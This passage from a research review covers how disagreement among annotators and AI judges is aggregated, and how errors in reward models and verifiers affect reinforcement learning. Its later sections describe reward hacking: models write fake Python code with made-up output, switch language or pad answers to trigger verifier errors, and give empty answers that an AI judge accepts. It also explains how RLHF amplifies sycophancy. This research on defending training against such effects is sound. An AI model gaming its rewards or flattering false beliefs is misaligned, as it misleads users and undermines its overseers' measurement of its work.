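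*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure of voting. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, but the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

### What counts as an error

Kohli's reference label on the first three datasets is the most common human answer, and people often disagree about these items. If 45 people out of 100 say a sentence follows and 35 say it neither follows nor is contradicted, a judge that gives the second answer is marked wrong even though 35 people agree with it. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of them, no label was chosen by even half of the people. The 22-point gap on MNLI therefore measures distance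 from the most common human answer, and some of it may be legitimate disagreement.

The judges may also share a convention that differs from the human one. The human majority labelled only 16.5% of the items as contradictions, but wrongly choosing "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the errors on the items that every judge got wrong. The whole panel seems to overuse the label, but the models could also be applying a stricter definition of contradiction than most people do, perhaps one learned from older datasets of the same kind. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right.

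But the correlation does not depend on disputed items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers instead of a human majority, they were worth 1.99.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate comes from simulated people, each of whose labels is a random draw from the 100 labels for that item. They have no personal habits to share, so their errors are correlated only because some items are harder than others. Real annotators who had read the same guidelines would probably provide fewer effective votes.

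### Taking shared errors into account

If annotators' errors are not independent, one option is to use a model that accounts for the dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes the votes with one number for each judge's general tendency and one for how strongly each pair of judges votes together. These numbers may differ between items whose true label is "yes" and items whose true label is "no". As in the Dawid–Skene method, an algorithm alternates between estimating the numbers and estimating the true labels, without an answer key.

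In a test with six judges, the method was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answers a question, compared with 80% for a majority vote. The figures were 79% and 69% for toxic comments, and 68% and 60% for whether a summary was accurate.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that correlation between judges can itself carry information. For example, every judge on a large panel might say "yes" half of the time, whatever the truth. If the true label is "no", the judges vote independently and split about evenly. If it is "yes", they tend to vote together, though as often for "no" as for "yes". A single vote is then uninformative, but the size of the majority reveals the true label almost perfectly. Real judges are unlikely to behave like this, but the example shows that the effective number of votes is not a strict limit on what a panel can reveal.

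Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that judges' scores depend partly on an answer's quality and partly on other features, such as its length. They look for patterns shared across many judges' scores, and treat the strongest one as quality and the rest as bias. With panels of 11 to 20 small models, at least one of the method's two versions beat majority voting on each of 12 datasets. The Dawid–Skene method did worse than majority voting on three of the six datasets where they tested it. On two of those three, in which people choose between chatbot replies, its accuracy was about 55%, compared with 70% for majority voting.

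These gains are much larger than Kohli's, though the judges and datasets were different, and nobody has yet reported how the methods do on Kohli's panel. Neither version of CARE is best everywhere, and on one dataset choosing the wrong one gives 54% accuracy instead of 70%. If the judges' strongest shared pattern is a preference for long answers, the method will treat that preference as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as a check, which adds evidence from outside the judges' votes.

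### Keeping the disagreement

All of these methods estimate one true label. When annotators have good reasons to disagree, a team may prefer to train a classifier on the disagreement itself.

The simplest way is to use proportions, often called soft labels. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the classifier's target is 60% toxic instead of simply "toxic". The usual training objective then penalizes a predicted probability p by

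−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.6. This is also the average of the penalties for the five labels taken one at a time, so training on proportions is equivalent to training on every annotator's label separately.

Training on the proportions of annotators' labels preserves uncertainty that a majority vote would discard. *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022) shows a blurry photograph of a deer that 33 people labelled as a dog, 13 as a deer and 4 as a horse. A majority vote would teach a classifier that the animal is certainly a dog. The proportions leave a 26% chance that it is a deer, but they still favour the wrong answer. For the same reason, they do not correct label overuse. In the A/B/C example, a classifier trained on proportions would still always rate C the most likely label.

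Proportions also discard who gave which label. A classifier can keep this information by having one output per annotator. Xu and Jurgens describe designs in which one shared part of the network processes the text and a small separate part for each annotator predicts their label. The team can then average the predictions or examine where they differ. Separate parts become impractical with thousands of annotators who label a few items each, so newer designs represent each person by a short list of numbers that the network learns. One of these, Jury Learning, lets the user choose the make-up of an imaginary jury and predicts how its members would vote.

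These designs make a model more likely to learn individual annotators' habits, whether those habits are viewpoints or mistakes. The model also has no outputs for people who did not label its training data.

### Separating carelessness from group differences

NUTMEG, the method of Ivey and colleagues, is designed to remove careless labels while keeping differences between groups of annotators. It builds on an earlier method, MACE, which assumes that an annotator either gives an item's true label or answers without regard to it. NUTMEG makes the same assumption but allows each group to have its own true label for an item.

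NUTMEG assumes that an annotator gives the label that is true for their group with a probability that reflects their competence, and otherwise chooses according to a personal habit, such as nearly always answering "no". It searches for the competence scores, habits and group labels that best explain the data. Suppose three men call a comment inoffensive and two women call it offensive. A majority vote would discard the women's answer. If both women usually agree with other women, NUTMEG keeps two labels, one for each group. If one of the women often gives answers that no group shares, NUTMEG gives her label less weight.

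Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly differed and the share of careless labels. Dawid–Skene, MACE, majority voting and two other methods recovered the majority's opinions well, but did worse on the minority's opinions as the groups differed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

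The method needs enough labels from the smaller group. In another simulation, 10% of labels were careless and the groups differed on 20% of items. NUTMEG recovered this share of the minority's opinions:

| Minority's share of annotators | 3 labels per item | 5 labels per item | 9 labels per item | 15 labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 72% | 82% | 89% |
| 20% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 99% |
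| 30% | 83% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Ivey and colleagues do not compare these figures with the baseline of assuming that the minority always agrees with the majority. That assumption would be right about 80% of the time, because the groups agree on 80% of items. With a 10% minority and five labels per item, NUTMEG does worse than this baseline. In that case, 59% of items have no label from the minority (0.9⁵), and the method has to infer the minority's opinion from other items. Asking more members of the small group to label each item would help more than collecting extra labels at random.

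NUTMEG had mixed results on real data. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from annotators whose age, gender, race and education were known. They trained classifiers on labels from NUTMEG, MACE, a majority vote or individual annotators, and compared the predicted proportions with the labels of people who had not contributed to the training data. For politeness, NUTMEG was significantly better than the alternatives when the researchers grouped people by age, gender or education, but not by race. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than any other.

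Ivey and colleagues think disagreement about offensiveness did not match these group divisions. Some comments could be read as sincere or sarcastic, and others were compliments containing a swear word, which only some people mind. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographic details do little to predict how a person will rate a text.

NUTMEG's central assumption, that each group has one true label per item, also limits it. A competent annotator who often disagrees with their own group looks careless, and if everyone in a group misunderstands the guidelines in the same way, NUTMEG records their mistake as the group's true label.

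### Matching the method to the disagreement

Reidsma and Carletta's distinction between noise and patterns suggests that no single method suits every dataset. Uma and colleagues tested this idea on five datasets whose annotators disagreed for different reasons. They trained classifiers on soft labels, with and without an adjustment called automatic temperature scaling. The adjusted classifier learns from each item's features how much to sharpen or flatten its predicted probabilities. It can flatten them for items that look ambiguous, which also reduces those items' influence on training.

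| Dataset | Main reasons for disagreement | Accuracy without adjustment | Accuracy with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe (outdoor scenes) | Overlapping labels | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Word classes in tweets | Ambiguous language | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Phrase Detectives (whether a text has mentioned something before) | Ambiguity, carelessness and interface problems | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | Blurry images | 66.6% | 63.9% |
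| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | Annotators' political views | 77.8% | 76.8% |

The adjustment significantly improved accuracy only on LabelMe, where a picture of an office block in a city can fit both "tall building" and "inside city", so annotators had to pick one more or less at random. Uma and colleagues suggest that the adjustment works when disagreement resembles random noise and fails when it comes from annotators' biases, with ambiguous language somewhere in between.

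This is plausible but far from established. Only one dataset showed a gain. The significant loss was on CIFAR-10H, where annotators disagreed because the pictures were blurry, not because the annotators were biased. On ArMIS, the clearest case of bias, the one-point loss was not significant and equals one or two of the 145 test tweets. The datasets also differed in size, task and the type of classifier used.

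The number and quality of the annotators matter too. Uma and colleagues report that simple proportions made the best soft labels for CIFAR-10H, where about 50 people labelled each image and mostly agreed. For Phrase Detectives, whose players varied much more in quality, MACE's estimated probabilities worked best. With two or three annotators per item, a proportion is a very rough estimate of how people in general would answer, and one careless person can change it by a half or a third.

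## When the labels are rewards

The items in the datasets discussed so far existed before training began, but in reinforcement learning the model produces them during training. It writes an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A classifier learns only the errors already in its training labels, while reinforcement learning can also make a rare grading error common by steering the model towards answers that the grader wrongly rewards.

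### Preference labels

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of response they choose, and developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. Standard reward models treat disagreement between annotators as noise, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most of it to causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style.

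Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied how annotators' leanings pass into reward models. They took 2,500 pairs of responses from the training data of four reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite other responses, changing mainly the amount of jargon, and asked three people to compare each pair of versions. The reward models favoured jargon far more often than people did, and contradicted the human majority on over half of the pairs. The researchers reduced this disagreement by 17 points by fine-tuning the models on extra examples in which the jargon-laden response lost.

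The reward models did not exaggerate every preference. They favoured lists over ordinary prose about 90% of the time, but so did the people who judged the same pairs. They were no more likely than people to prefer flattering responses.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that a chatbot can depart from annotators' preferences even when its reward model matches them exactly. Suppose a user states a false belief, which the chatbot initially agrees with half the time and corrects half the time, and annotators prefer agreement 55% of the time. Reward models usually set the difference between two responses' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one to the other, so agreement scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β), where β is the strength of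 the optimization. The chatbot therefore agrees 55% of the time at β = 1, matching the annotators, but 88% of the time at β = 10.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models and found that agreeing responses scored higher on average than correct ones for roughly 30% to 40% of such prompts. When they generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts as the number of responses grew, and less common on the others.

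A rising reward is not evidence that the responses are improving. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped half of the preference labels at random, which left no information in them, then trained a reward model on the result and used it to pick the best of up to 64 responses. According to a reward model trained on the original labels, the picks were no better than random ones. The corrupted model's scores for those picks still rose with the number of responses, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, even when the scores are meaningless.

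### Random verifier errors and J

When answers can be checked, a verifier can supply the reward. The verifier may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, a set of tests for code, or another AI model. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects.

In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the model answers each question several times. An answer's advantage depends on how far its reward is above or below the average for that question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

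Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, in both cases at random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The difference of 0.7 is what pushes the model towards right answers, and with a perfect verifier it would be 1. In general, the difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The same factor appeared in the formula for classifiers whose annotators miss some toxic comments and wrongly flag harmless ones. Unequal error rates also shifted the classifier's threshold there, but they have no such effect here, because training compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all their rewards changes nothing. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of an adjustment but not its direction.

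In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out how J affects training. If J is above zero, right answers become steadily more common, however noisy the verifier. If J is zero, as when the verifier accepts half of all answers at random, the model drifts without improving. If J is below zero, wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones, and the model gets worse until it is almost never right.

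They tested this on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. They randomly changed some of the verdicts and trained the model for 1,410 steps, repeating each setting five times.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
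| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results match the predictions, including the near-total failure when J is only slightly negative. At a J of 0.3, false positives did slightly more damage than false negatives, and the equations give a reason to expect this. The model began with about 87% of its answers wrong, so accepting 70% of them added far more random variation to the rewards than rejecting 70% of the few right ones. The same equations predict that false negatives will slow training more than false positives once most answers are right.

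Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at a J of 0.5. In their equations, that figure holds when half of the answers are right and both error rates are 25%. With the same verifier, progress is about three times slower than with a perfect one when the model is 90% accurate, and almost nine times slower when it is 99% accurate. A team with a fixed budget may therefore have to stop training before its model reaches the level the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show whether models trained with errors eventually catch up, because every run with errors was still below the run without them when training stopped.

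Some training methods also penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that accuracy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on J, so even unlimited training would not close the gap.

### Systematic errors in arithmetic

The two error rates stay constant if the errors are random, but change with the model's answers if the errors depend on something in the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that they could always calculate the right answer and track real accuracy. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question.

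They added one type of error at a time to an otherwise correct verifier. The random errors rejected some right answers or accepted some wrong ones. The systematic false negatives rejected right answers because of their format. The systematic false positives accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number, or any answer containing a chosen word. Egashira and colleagues then tested the trained models on 500 new questions:

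| Verifier's errors during training | Qwen: answers right | OLMo: answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| **Random** | | |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| **Systematic false negatives** | | |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
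| Rejects answers that do not use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| **Systematic false positives** | | |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers less than 100% off | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen was right 21% or 53% of the time and OLMo 16% or 28%, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers.

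According to Egashira and colleagues, random errors and systematic false negatives delay a model's progress, but it eventually reaches a similar level to one trained without errors. This fits Qwen well but OLMo less well, since randomly rejecting half of the right answers still lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points after 500 steps.

A model can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo padded its answers with repeated words, so the language-identification program no longer classified them as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. If the verifier instead rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the model can't learn to avoid the rejections, because it gets no information about that kind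 of question.

The systematic false positives caused lasting damage. Egashira and colleagues found that when the verifier accepted answers that were roughly right, accuracy rose and then plateaued. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and J had fallen from its starting value almost to zero. If all four answers to a question earn a reward of 1, the average is also 1 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question.

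Rewarding "Certainly" also led to a plateau, but rewarding "python" made accuracy fall almost to zero. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly worked through the sum as before. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a computer program and made up the program's output. In one example it gave about −33 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

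Rad and colleagues' theory predicts a collapse only when J is negative, which is impossible here because this verifier never rejects a right answer. The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. In the "python" experiment, however, an answer that looked like a program always earned a reward, while an attempt to work out the sum earned one only when the result was right. Training therefore favoured answers that looked like programs, even though a right answer never earned less than a wrong one.

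### Predicting whether a model will collapse

To explain why the two words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues introduce conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a given word or phrase. They calculate an answer's true advantage by taking its reward from the correct verifier, subtracting the average reward for the question, and dividing the result by the standard deviation.

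Suppose two of the four answers to a question are right. Each right answer has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a phrase occurs in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or +0.33. If it occurs in one right answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.33. A positive value means answers with the phrase tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same questions.

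Egashira and colleagues tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers, training OLMo once for each. They give four examples:

| Phrase that the verifier accepts | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Answers right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

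Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. These phrases appear in normal working, so they spread as the model learned to do the sums, until the verifier accepted nearly everything. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. If such phrases were rare, they mostly disappeared before training could reinforce them, and did no harm.

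The same verifier can therefore be dangerous for one model and harmless for another. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word during training and learned about as well as it did with a correct verifier.

The verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much it harms training. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted answers near the right number to those on one side, either above or below. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the model towards guessing too high or too low.

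To see why, suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's answers are usually off by a few units. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the model can aim for 100 and will sometimes be exactly right. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, many answers aimed at 100 will fall just short. The model gets more reward by aiming for 105, but then it is rarely exactly right.

Errors that occur only some of the time are harder to exploit. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower than usual but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error at all and learned almost normally. Randomness therefore protected training, even though it didn't help the verifier recognize right answers.

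The main results held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a version of OLMo with 32 billion parameters. But the task was artificial, and most runs had only one type of error. Combining errors made the outcome harder to predict. When the verifier accepted "Certainly" but rejected anything in English, OLMo collapsed, while Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and stopped using the word.

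### Occasional use of a correct verifier

A correct verifier may be too expensive to use at every training step, so Egashira and colleagues tested whether using one at only some steps would be enough. For errors that cause a plateau, using it once every 10 steps was mostly enough to keep accuracy rising, though more slowly than usual. For "python", using it once every 10 steps slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

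In most cases the model continued to trigger the error, but learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so it stopped influencing training, and the model learned almost entirely from the steps with the correct verifier. This explains why the method works. It is slow because only one step in ten uses the correct verifier, so most of the computation does not improve the model.

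### Evidence from real verifiers

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude, much as Egashira and colleagues do, that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often it occurs. They also show that real verifiers err in different directions. Programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers, for example because the format is unexpected, while tests of computer code err mostly by accepting wrong ones, because they don't cover every case.

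AI judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. An AI judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. Even 0.50 may be too favourable to the judge, because J doesn't measure how easily a model can learn to trigger the judge's errors.

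Some judges accept answers that have almost no content. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model ten times with an AI judge as the verifier. The model collapsed in five of the runs, mostly into giving empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on the false positives they had found prevented these collapses, but a new search found other wrong answers that the fine-tuned judge still accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Adding more judges may not help much either, given how few effective votes Kohli's panel of nine provided.

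Random errors do much less harm in most of the studies, but not in all. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. The distribution of errors also matters. In a study by Plesner and colleagues, reversing up to 15% of rewards for whole groups of answers lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3 to 4.7 points.

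Annotators' mistakes can reach the verifier through the answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier research underestimated the harm because the labels it treated as all wrong included correct ones. They built a stricter set whose answer key consisted of wrong answers from a model. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy across five maths tests fell steadily as the share of these labels grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. Real annotators' mistakes in a task of writing database queries lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

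If the answer key contains a mistake that the model often makes, the verifier rewards that mistake and rejects the right answer every time the question comes up. The errors in such labels are therefore not random, and a correction designed for random errors failed on these labels even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

Systematic false positives are not always harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about 105 per task. The original tests are "leaky" in that they consistently accept certain wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, and Zhang could rule out a difference of more than about 0.75 points. Two other small models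 gave similar results.

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made instead of teaching it new ones. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and false positives did not become more common during training. The arithmetic experiments plausibly differed because a word like "python" earned a reward on every question, while a gap in the tests for one programming task is of little use on the next.

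The experiment is also a weaker test of false positives than it first appears. Zhang checked the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and could confirm only about 48% as wrong, so the larger set evidently rejected some correct programs. The models were small and the main training runs lasted only 400 steps, so a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might still find a weakness that many tasks share.

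Any account based on J is hard to reconcile with other findings. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have a J of zero, and its score on a maths test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The test may have been in Qwen's training data, since the model could complete over half of the questions when given the first 60% of each. Another possible explanation is that a quirk of the training algorithm strengthens behaviours that a model already has, and that Qwen's happen to be useful.

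This uncertainty affects much of the evidence, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most used maths problems. The tolerance of random errors that many of these studies report may partly be due to those models and tests.

Nearly all published error rates for verifiers also come from fixed sets of answers, but a model's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite one AI judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from the strongest. Nobody has yet measured directly whether the same thing happens as a single model improves. If it does, a verifier that passes a check before training could be accepting most wrong answers by the end.
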